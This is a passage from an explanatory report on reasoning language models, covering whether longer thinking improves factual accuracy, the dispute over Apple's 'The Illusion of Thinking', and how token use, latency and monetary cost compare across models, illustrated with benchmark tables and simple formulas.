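ListQA reports similar results. Its 9,045 questions each require between three and ten facts, such as the songs for which a singer received a certain nomination. All eight models that ran in both modes improved with thinking, by 2.7 to 9.2 points on an F1 score for the facts in the list. Giving a model the relevant Wikipedia page helped far more, adding between 34 and 65 points across nine models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 34.6% without thinking, 37.9% with it, and 84.7% when it had the page.

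### Does thinking for longer help further?

Thinking for longer doesn't reliably improve a reasoning model's recall of facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models at different lengths of thinking on SimpleQA, FRAMES and a third set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest effort, but its accuracy barely changed. The main exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models, which had often failed to finish thinking on the smallest budgets.

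Longer thinking often changed how willing a model was to answer. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, the share of questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

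The researchers think part of the cause is confirmation bias. In one of gpt-oss-20b's chains, a tentative guess that someone received an honour in 2005 gradually became near certainty, supported by invented details. They also found that wrong final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the model's chains at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared later when measured in tokens.

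There is also a theoretical limit. Without outside information, a model can use only what its weights contain, and thinking can't add to it. If m answers are equally plausible and the weights hold I bits of information about which is right, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ m

If a question has 1,000 plausible answers and the model has 5 bits of information about which is correct, it will be wrong at least 1 − 6 ÷ 9.97 = 40% of the time, however long it thinks. Switching thinking on can still improve accuracy within this limit, because a model may contain a fact that it fails to produce in an immediate answer, and a short search of its memory may be enough to find it. After that, longer thinking recovers little more.

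Longer thinking can help when a model is able to search, because it can then bring in new information. With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 200 hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

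### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that thinking has limits came from Apple in June 2025. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. One was Tower of Hanoi. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, and found three ranges of difficulty:

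- On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better.
- On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

In one of the comparisons behind this result, both kinds of model had the same total number of tokens. A model without thinking uses fewer tokens per attempt, so it could make many attempts at a puzzle and succeed if any of them was right. This explains part of its advantage on small puzzles.

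As the puzzles got larger, the thinking models used more tokens up to a point and then fewer, even though they were mostly far below their token limits. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help them solve larger puzzles.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three main objections to Apple's tests. First, the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple counted failure to solve such puzzles against the models. Third, when Lawsen asked for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the test had few trials. Listing all 32,767 moves would take roughly 330,000 tokens, at about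 10 tokens a move.

Apple's revised paper leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Its main results still hold. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks, while Lawsen calculates that a 64,000-token limit is enough to list the moves for about 12. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limit and suggests instead that the models cut long lists short. But Apple found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that merely stopped early would leave its list incomplete rather than make a wrong move.

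Compounding errors can explain much of the collapse on Tower of Hanoi. If a model made one mistake in about 40 moves, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 0.2% of the time. Compounding errors don't explain why the models thought less about larger puzzles, or why they failed on River Crossing within a few moves. Apple suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

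Apple responded to the test that used programs by saying it wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The puzzle sizes at which these models failed are from early 2025, and newer models may well solve larger puzzles.

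## How many tokens do reasoning models use, and do those that use most score best?

In tests from 2026 that gave reasoning models the same questions, average use ranged from about 1,600 to more than 100,000 tokens per question, depending on the model. The models that used the most tokens were not reliably the most accurate. Within a single model, longer answers are wrong more often, in large part because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

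### How much do models write?

In 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted the output tokens that models used on one suite of tests: 7 million for GPT-4.1, 72 million for o4-mini at high effort and 130 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two reasoning models used about 10 and 19 times as many tokens as GPT-4.1, the general-purpose model. These totals can't be compared with the figures in the company's *Comparison of Models* from December 2026, which are average output tokens per task on a changed set of nine tests, several of which have the model work as an agent.

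For questions with a single answer, OckBench has detailed counts for 37 combinations of model and effort setting, up to May 2026. These are some of them:

| Model and setting | Weights | Accuracy | Average generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | Closed | 26.0% | 260 |
| GPT-5.5, low | Closed | 75.0% | 1,603 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | Closed | 82.0% | 3,177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 76.0% | 3,263 |
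| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 67.5% | 26,178 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 75.0% | 42,243 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | Open | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 21.5% | 116,222 |

Four of these settings scored between 82% and 84.5%, yet the one that used the most tokens used 26 times as many as the one that used the fewest. An ordinary test would probably show a smaller difference, because Du and colleagues chose the 200 questions on which token counts varied most. They chose them from a large pool, after dropping questions that nearly all or almost none of their trial models could answer.

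Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a narrower range among 25 reasoning models, whose averages ran from 2,048 to 15,046 tokens, a factor of about seven. They tested the models on CogniLoad, which describes several people, applies a series of changes to them (for example, "the people wearing green socks" now like different music) and asks about one person at the end. A limit of 32,768 tokens for question and answer together capped the longest reasoning chains.

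Answers have also grown longer over time. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions were growing about fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. But from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the average answer length on OckBench fell by 74%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

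### Three sources of variation

The number of tokens used to answer a question depends on the model, the question and chance. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, measured all three effects by testing five reasoning models and four general-purpose ones on eight benchmarks. The tasks included mathematics, science, calendar planning, navigation and two kinds of problem that get very hard for computers as they grow. In most cases each model answered every question five times, so differences between questions can be separated from differences between runs.

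Models with similar accuracy used very different numbers of tokens. On GPQA, the science test, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 76% and 78%, but o3-mini used about twice as many tokens as o1, and Claude used about three times as many as o3-mini. Claude used comparatively few tokens on AIME 2025, where DeepSeek's R1 used at least five times as many and scored within three points of it. So a model that uses many tokens on one kind of task may not do so on another.

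Reasoning models generally wrote more on harder problems, but their accuracy did not always hold up. In the calendar task, where the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone's availability, time zone and priorities, token use rose steadily with difficulty and accuracy held up fairly well. In the travelling salesman problem, where the model looks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start, token use levelled off after about the sixth level of difficulty while accuracy fell quickly. On GPQA, every reasoning model used more tokens on chemistry questions than on physics questions but did much better at physics. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge.

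A question's familiarity also seems to affect token use. In August 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reported that models wrote least about famous logic puzzles in their original form, such as the Monty Hall problem, and more about altered versions. An impossible version of another well-known puzzle produced the longest reasoning chains, as models tried many solutions before giving up. But changing the numbers in two AIME problems made almost no difference to how much models wrote.

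The third source is variation between runs of the same model on the same question. The software picks each token partly at random, so a different choice early on can lead the model to another method or an extra round of checking. Balachandran and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the token counts from five runs of each question, then averaged these over the benchmark. For example, if five runs used 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 11,000 tokens, the mean would be 7,000 and the standard deviation about 2,900. Token counts varied even on questions that a model got right all five times, most of all for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the bill for a single request is hard to predict.

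Variation between runs matters much less for averages. If every question had a standard deviation of 2,900 tokens, an average over 100 questions would be off by about 290 tokens (2,900 ÷ √100). Such variation can't explain why one model uses five times as many tokens as another over a whole benchmark.

### Do models that write more score higher?

One way to check is to rank models by length and by accuracy and see how well the two orders agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

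ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The published figures for OckBench and CogniLoad give these correlations between accuracy and average length:

| Test | Models or settings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
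| OckBench, all settings | 37 | 0.13 |
| OckBench, without the two that had reasoning off | 35 | about 0 |
| – closed models only | 17 | 0.40 |
| – open-weight models only | 18 | 0.25 |
| CogniLoad | 25 | 0.21 |

Across all the OckBench settings that used reasoning, answer length and accuracy are unrelated. Among closed models and among open-weight models, longer answers go with somewhat higher accuracy. The relation disappears when the groups are combined because the open-weight models wrote far more but had a median accuracy of 56.5%, against 76% for the closed ones. The correlations within groups are weak evidence. With 17 or 18 settings, a correlation below about 0.48 could plausibly be due to chance, and seven of the closed settings come from only two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at different effort levels.

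Kaiser and colleagues report a much higher correlation for CogniLoad, 0.63, but it answers a different question. It compares accuracy with accuracy per thousand tokens, which they call efficiency and break down as follows:

efficiency = 1,000 × share of attempts finished × accuracy on finished attempts ÷ average tokens

The first two factors multiply to give the overall accuracy, so accurate models tend to score well on efficiency however accuracy relates to length. The formula is more useful for finding out why a model is inefficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy on CogniLoad, 75% and 76%, but o4-mini was more than twice as efficient. Gemini was right on 97% of the attempts it finished, but it finished only 77% of them and wrote more than twice as much. With a higher limit, it would probably have written even more and been more accurate.

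On General365, the set of puzzles that need only school knowledge, Liu and colleagues found that models using more tokens were generally more accurate, though they give no coefficient. Several leading models averaged 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, but the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, used only about 14,000. The comparison also includes three models without thinking, which may account for part of the trend.

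Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, provide a clear case of a model that wrote more and did worse. They tested four models on 21 types of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each type at each level. Kimi K2 used the most tokens at every level and GPT-5 the fewest:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8%, 4,154 tokens | 77.1%, 10,602 tokens |
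| Easy for people | 69.5%, 10,180 tokens | 56.2%, 29,714 tokens |
| Normal for people | 58.1%, 17,274 tokens | 41.0%, 43,751 tokens |
| Hard for people | 5.7%, 19,862 tokens | 1.0%, 61,307 tokens |

Kimi K2 generated 2.5 to 3.1 times as many tokens as GPT-5 and was less accurate throughout. DeepSeek V3.2 matched Kimi K2's average accuracy of 43.8% with about a third fewer tokens.

Differences in ability between models can also explain why longer answers are linked to lower scores. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model used 4.4 times as many tokens on OckBench as the 397-billion-parameter model and got less than a third as many questions right. On the mathematics questions, the smaller model averaged about 200,000 tokens and 9% accuracy, so it probably made no progress on many of its attempts.

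The level of detail within a reasoning chain also has no consistent effect. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) compared the number of words per reasoning step with success at programming problems and found that the relation differed between models.

### Why long answers are wrong more often

The Kimi K2 and GPT-5 results also show that as the puzzles get harder, each model writes more and gets fewer right. Anyone who pooled all the puzzles would find that long answers were usually worse, and might conclude that thinking too long causes mistakes.

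That conclusion doesn't follow, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones:

| | Tokens per answer | Right with thinking | Right without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 1,000 | 95% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 10,000 | 50% | 10% |

Thinking improves accuracy on both kinds of question, and it helps most on the hard ones, where the model thinks longest. But with thinking on, wrong answers average about 9,200 tokens and right answers about 4,100, because 25 of the 27.5 expected errors are on hard questions. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both length and accuracy, which creates a correlation between them.

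Real data show the same pattern. On CogniLoad, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones, excluding attempts that hit the limit. Berdoz and colleagues examined the individual claims in the reasoning chains of the three open-weight models. They had a language model extract the claims, such as which square of the grid holds a tent, and checked them with the puzzle software. Chains with more tokens tended to have a smaller share of true claims (a correlation of −0.58). They attribute this mainly to difficulty, because harder puzzles produce longer chains. In chains that reached the solution, extra length was associated mostly with more checking and side work rather than with more of the steps that led to the answer (a correlation of 0.53).

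Difficulty may not fully explain the link between length and errors. Models can also reach a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one as they keep reasoning, which would strengthen the link. The correlation alone can't show how often this happens.

### What a controlled test needs

Comparing several runs of one model on one question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy. A run may be long because the model made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to correct it. Long runs would then be less accurate than short ones, even if stopping them early would have lowered their accuracy further.

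A controlled test therefore has to set the amount of thinking rather than leave it to the model. The closest approximation is to run one model at several effort levels, repeating each question several times at each level with a high token limit.

Adjusting for length with statistics is a weaker substitute, and it works only if the models write answers of similar length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* applied it to small models that read images as well as text. DatologyAI's own 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per answer and was 69.1% accurate, while Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 and was 70.4% accurate. The two models' length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, too little to estimate how they would compare at equal length.

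Retraining a model to write less can also show whether it needed all those tokens. Du and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model further reinforcement learning with a penalty for length, which was stricter on questions that were easy for the model. Its average token use on OckBench's mathematics questions fell by 43%, from 41,415 to 23,671, and its accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%. The gain in accuracy could be chance, but much of what the model had been writing was evidently unnecessary, at least at this low level of accuracy.

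A model also uses more tokens when it tries the same question repeatedly. Balachandran and colleagues ran GPT-4o many times on each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. This raised its score on the easier travelling salesman problems from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but barely helped on the harder ones. The method assumes a checker that always picks out the right answer, which users rarely have.

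That assumption matters most on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, the best of five attempts by GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average, and the researchers take this to mean that an ordinary model often finds a correct line of reasoning. But each question has four options, so five independent random guesses would include the right one 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time, which is about the same as the reasoning models' scores. The GPQA result is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

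### Do open-weight models still use more tokens?

In 2025, the difference in token use between open-weight and closed models depended on the task. Nous Research gave a small set of questions to both kinds of model, five times each. On trivial questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", open-weight models used about three times as many tokens as closed models on average, and the Magistral models used up to ten times as many as the most efficient closed models. On mathematics and logic puzzles, open-weight models used less than twice as many.

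Open-weight models still used more tokens than closed ones in early 2026, at least on some tests. In the grid puzzles, the three open-weight models used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as GPT-5. On OckBench, the median was about 43,700 tokens for open-weight settings and 3,300 for closed ones with reasoning on, a factor of 13. OckBench selected questions on which models differ in length, so this result doesn't show that the gap had widened since 2025. Du and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, but that compares DeepSeek at maximum effort with GPT-5.4 at medium effort. DeepSeek used only 2.9 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as accurate.

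In CogniLoad, however, open-weight and closed models used similar numbers of tokens. The median was about 6,900 for the 17 open-weight models and 7,300 for the eight closed ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used more than R1. The open-weight models were still generally less accurate.

How a developer trains its models probably affects token use more than whether it publishes the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has open weights and was among the models that used the fewest tokens in the Nous Research study. One problem in the study asked for the largest yield among six apple trees that produce 990 apples in total. The yields form an arithmetic sequence, and the largest is double the smallest. They must therefore be 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 times the same number. The total is 45 times that number, so the number is 22 and the largest yield is 220. On average, gpt-oss-120b used 268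 thinking tokens on this problem, and a version of R1 used 3,104. The gpt-oss-120b reasoning chain was written in clipped phrases, with little rechecking after it reached the answer.

Nous Research suggests that closed developers shortened their models' reasoning to save money, while DeepSeek and Alibaba let theirs grow longer to get better results. Both groups have released newer models since OckBench's token counts in May 2026, so the gap may have changed again.

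## How much longer do reasoning models take?

With thinking turned on, the same model can take a few seconds to several minutes longer on a task, depending mostly on how much it writes. Models also write at different speeds, so a fast reasoning model sometimes finishes before a slow general-purpose one.

### From tokens to seconds

Because a model writes one token at a time, a longer chain takes longer to finish. Latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the whole answer, is roughly

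latency = wait for the first token + generated tokens ÷ output speed

Qwen3-4B writes an average of 1,943 tokens with thinking off and 8,728 with thinking on. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, this takes about 19 seconds and 87 seconds, respectively. These times exclude the initial wait, during which the request travels to the server and may queue there before the model processes the prompt. Processing the prompt takes much less time per token than writing because the model can process the whole prompt at once.

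Users may care about the time to the first token, to the first token of the answer, or to the complete answer. If 8,000 of Qwen's 8,728 tokens were thinking tokens, the answer would begin about 80 seconds after the first of them and finish seven seconds later. Someone reading in a chat window mostly notices the wait before the answer begins, while a program may need the complete answer before it can continue.

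It is easy to count part of the time twice. When a provider hides the thinking, the first token a customer receives may already belong to the answer. The wait for that token then includes the thinking time, so only the time for the answer's tokens needs to be added. Definitions of speed also differ. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* measures tokens per second after the first ones arrive, which suits the formula above. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* divides the tokens by the whole duration of the request, so its speeds already include the initial wait.

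When a model works as an agent, running its tools adds to the total time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated how long Claude Fable 5 would take to complete a long office task, such as building a financial model. Generating about 139,000 tokens at 91 tokens a second would take 25.5 minutes, and tools would add 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes on the same tasks, and GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort took 11. Tools accounted for only about 12% of the time.

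### Measured times

In mid-2025, Zellinger and Thomson timed six models on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. The reasoning models took up to 10 times as long as the general-purpose ones and cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. Most answers seem to have taken between about 3 seconds and a minute. The general-purpose models had instructions to reason step by step, which probably narrowed the gap.

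Cost rose more than time partly because some of the reasoning models had higher prices per token. R1's output cost $8 per million tokens, almost nine times as much as Llama 3.3 70B's. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 had identical prices, so any difference in their costs came from the number of tokens. On harder questions, the output of both kinds of model grew by similar proportions. Because the reasoning models wrote more on easier questions too, harder questions added more seconds to their answers.

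More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*, which covers two models that callers can run with or without thinking. These are the times from September 2026:

| Model and setting | First answer token | Complete 500-token answer | Average benchmark task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 13 s | 2,000 |
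| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 1.8 s | 5.2 s | 17 s | 3,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 2.3 s | 5.7 s | 32 s | 4,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 9.7 s | 13.2 s | 97 s | 14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra-high | 34.6 s | 37.7 s | 147 s | 24,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 123.3 s | 126.4 s | 257 s | 41,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 1.3 s | 9.0 s | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 1.8 s | 9.7 s | 150 s | 15,000 |
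| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 2.4 s | 9.9 s | 263 s | 27,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 11.3 s | 18.4 s | 392 s | 44,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra-high | 48.4 s | 55.4 s | 559 s | 65,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, max | 141.3 s | 147.7 s | 942 s | 118,000 |

The slowdown depends on the measure and the effort level. Compared with no reasoning, Luna at max effort takes about 149 times as long to start answering, 31 times as long to finish a 500-token answer and 19 times as long to complete an average benchmark task. At low effort, reasoning adds only about four seconds per task.

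Artificial Analysis calculates the time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the output speed. Luna's figures are consistent with this calculation, but Sonnet's are not, because 118,000 tokens at its listed speed of 77 tokens a second would take about 1,530 seconds rather than 942. The task times may use a speed from another host or another day. It is therefore safer to compare time per task between Sonnet's own settings than between Sonnet and Luna.

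### Longer times and lower scores

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, gave models 115 problems about such languages, at five levels of complexity. In one, the model has to simulate a simple machine that checks whether "abba" is a palindrome, then report how many steps the machine took, how it ended and how many marks it made. Accuracy is the share of problems with every part right:

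| Model | Average time over the five levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 s | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 s | 20.9% |
| o3 | 42 s | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking off | 66 s | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 s | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76 s | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 119 s | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 236 s | 20.9% |

The slower models were not reliably more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, which probably ran with its thinking mode off, matched GPT-5's accuracy in less than a fifth of the time.

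Dong and colleagues also checked whether each model did worse on the problems that took it longer. For ten models at five levels, they correlated time with the pass ratio, the average share of a problem's parts that the model got right. The correlation was negative in 46 of the 50 cases. Most of these correlations are small enough that they could individually be due to chance, since each level has fewer than 30 problems. The 50 correlations also aren't independent, because every model worked on the same problems.

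Dong and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that models which run for a long time are struggling rather than thinking productively. That is plausible, but difficult questions would produce the same pattern, as they do with token counts. Unclear questions might also contribute. The palindrome problem has two different rules for the same situation, so the solver has to guess which applies. A model could easily spend a long time on that and still lose points.

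Ordinary programs solved the same problems in under a millisecond and made no mistakes. The models took at least 10,000 times as long, and in the slowest cases more than 350,000 times. This comparison leaves out the time needed to write the program, which matters if the problem will come up only once. For a check that a company runs thousands of times a day, it makes more sense to have a model write the program once than to have it reason through every case.

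### Repeated checking

Many data systems call a model several times per question, and the number of calls can matter more than the choice of model. Huang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACTS-SQL*, describe a system at ByteDance that turns plain-language requests into database queries. The model drafts a query, runs it, looks for mistakes and goes back to an earlier step if its interpretation turns out to be wrong. The table compares a single attempt with a simpler method, in which a language model reviews the draft, and with the full system:

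| Model | One attempt | With a review | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.8%, 6 s | 47.4%, 27 s | 53.6%, 219 s |
| o3 | 40.6%, 18 s | 51.9%, 35 s | 56.4%, 277 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7%, 6 s | 23.0%, 13 s | 23.9%, 39 s |

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and API users couldn't turn its reasoning off completely, but the paper calls it a non-reasoning model and attributes o3's longer times to reasoning. The study therefore compares two reasoning models, though GPT-5 may have been reasoning very little. R1 also reasons, and its single attempts were as quick as GPT-5's.

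The token counts can't explain the difference either, because they leave out hidden thinking. With o3, the full system produced about 9,000 visible tokens per request in 277 seconds, or only 32 tokens a second. This could be because o3 wrote slowly, because it wrote many hidden tokens, or because other parts of the system took some of the time. Oddly, o3 took 17.5 seconds with another correction method, slightly less than the 18.2 seconds for a single attempt. Either the correction times leave out the first draft or the times vary a lot between runs.

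Even with these problems, it is clear that repeated checking takes much longer than a single attempt. The full system took GPT-5 about 35 times as long as one attempt and o3 about 15 times as long, whereas o3's single attempts took only three times as long as GPT-5's. A review raised GPT-5's accuracy by 10.7 points and brought its time to 27 seconds. The full system added another 6.2 points but took more than three minutes longer. Huang and colleagues call the delay moderate, but someone waiting for a query result might find it long.

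### Why token counts don't fix the time

The same model can generate tokens at different speeds on different days. Luna at extra-high effort ran at 160 tokens a second in the comparison with Sonnet 5 but at 118 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3*. At 24,000 tokens, a task would take 150 seconds at the faster speed and 203 at the slower.

Hardware and model size set the basic speed. For each token, the chips read from memory the weights needed to produce it. If those weights take up 30 gigabytes and a chip reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 100 tokens a second for one user. A smaller model, or one spread over more chips, can go faster, so a small reasoning model may write several thousand tokens in the time a large model takes to write a few hundred.

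Providers also process requests from many users together in batches. If 50 users share the chip in this example, each reading of the weights can yield 50 tokens, one per user, so the cost per token falls sharply. But larger batches require more computation in each round, so each user's tokens arrive more slowly. A busy server may use larger batches or make new requests wait. Providers can keep batches small to offer faster service at a higher price. Long reasoning chains also slow generation slightly, because the calculation for each new token involves all the earlier ones.

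With parallel sampling, a model makes several attempts at a question at the same time, so the wait depends on the longest attempt rather than the total number of tokens. Suppose a model makes five attempts, using 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 11,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, they take 350 seconds one after another but only 110 seconds in parallel. The customer pays for 35,000 tokens either way. In the formal-language study, taking the most common answer from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 12.5% to 17.4%. Making 32 attempts would use about 32 times as many tokens as making one, but running them in parallel would increase the wait by far less.

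Response times can include steps other than generating text, such as web searches. *When Grok Meets ChatGPT & Deepseek* (2026) compared answer times on 25 structured tasks and found that GPT-4o was fastest, on average 2.2 times as fast as Grok. DeepSeek's R1 was also faster than Grok on average, but it had occasional long delays, which the article attributes to web searches.

### When a reasoning model finishes first

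If two models have similar initial waits, the reasoning model finishes first when its advantage in speed is greater than its disadvantage in tokens:

speed of reasoning model ÷ speed of other model > tokens of reasoning model ÷ tokens of other model

With Qwen3-4B's token multiplier of 4.5, a thinking model would have to write 450 tokens a second to finish as soon as a general-purpose model that writes 100. A small model can be that much faster than a very large one, but a faster thinking model more often finishes first when it thinks only briefly.

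GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort completes a 500-token answer in 5.7 seconds, while Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning takes 9.0. Luna begins its answer about a second later but writes 148 tokens a second to Sonnet's 65. It could write roughly 700 thinking tokens and still finish at the same time as Sonnet. Sonnet finishes first on answers of under about 120 tokens, such as a category label or a single figure, because Luna's faster writing doesn't make up for its later start. At high effort, Luna thinks for longer and finishes after Sonnet even on the 500-token answer.

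A reasoning model can be both faster and more accurate than a general-purpose one. In the formal-language study, o3 took less time on average than DeepSeek V3.1 with thinking off at all five levels of complexity, and it solved more than twice as many problems. Dong and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to various hosts, so DeepSeek's times may partly reflect slow hosting.

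A model may even finish sooner with reasoning than without it. In December 2026, GPT-6 Luna at low effort had the shortest time per task in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at half a minute. The same model without reasoning ranked behind a model that took 1.5 minutes, so it apparently took at least three times as long. Given how Artificial Analysis calculates these times, the version without reasoning must have generated more tokens or generated them more slowly. Several of the benchmark's tasks require the model to work as an agent, and a little planning may have prevented some failed attempts.

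## How much more do reasoning models cost in money?

For a short question, turning thinking on multiplies the cost by roughly as much as it multiplies the output tokens, because customers pay for thinking tokens at the output price. With Qwen3-4B's token multiplier, the cost is about 4.5 times as high. Price lists are a poor guide to which model costs less to use, since a model with a low price per token may write so many tokens that it costs more than one with a higher price. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly, but customers can still pay more per question.

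### From tokens to a bill

Providers quote separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost of a request = input tokens × input price + generated tokens × output price

Many also offer discounts, for example on input they have recently processed or on work that can wait.

One AIME question shows how the formula can reverse a price ranking. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers match and the grand prize if all four do. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win her a prize and one wins the grand prize, so if she has won a prize, the chance that it is the grand prize is 1/115. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the answers of two models, which both solved it correctly in much the same way:

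| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Generated tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of the output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

GPT-5.2's price per output token is 4.7 times Gemini's, but Gemini's output was 12 times as long, so it cost about 2.6 times as much. The paper's March text lists 562 thinking tokens for GPT-5.2, but its figure shows that this is the length of the visible answer.

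Input makes up more of the cost when the model reads a long document. Suppose GPT-5.2 reads a contract of 40,000 tokens, at $1.75 per million input tokens, and writes an answer of 500 tokens. The request costs $0.077, of which $0.07 is for reading. If the model also writes 5,000 thinking tokens, it generates 11 times as many tokens, but the cost rises to $0.147, slightly less than double.

### When the model with the lower price costs more

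Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of questions in February and March 2026. The 11,872 questions covered mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, factual recall and open-ended chat. The table lists the models in order of price, which the researchers define as the input price plus the output price:

| Model | Input and output price per million | Thinking tokens, millions | Total cost | Share of cost spent on thinking |
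|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $0.30, $1.20 | 17 | $23 | 90% |
| GPT-5 Mini | $0.25, $2.00 | 23 | $53 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50, $3.00 | 209 | $643 | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60, $3.00 | 92 | $290 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | $1.00, $5.00 | 0.02 | $37 | under 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00, $12.00 | 92 | $1,169 | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75, $14.00 | 34 | $527 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00, $25.00 | 24 | $768 | 79% |

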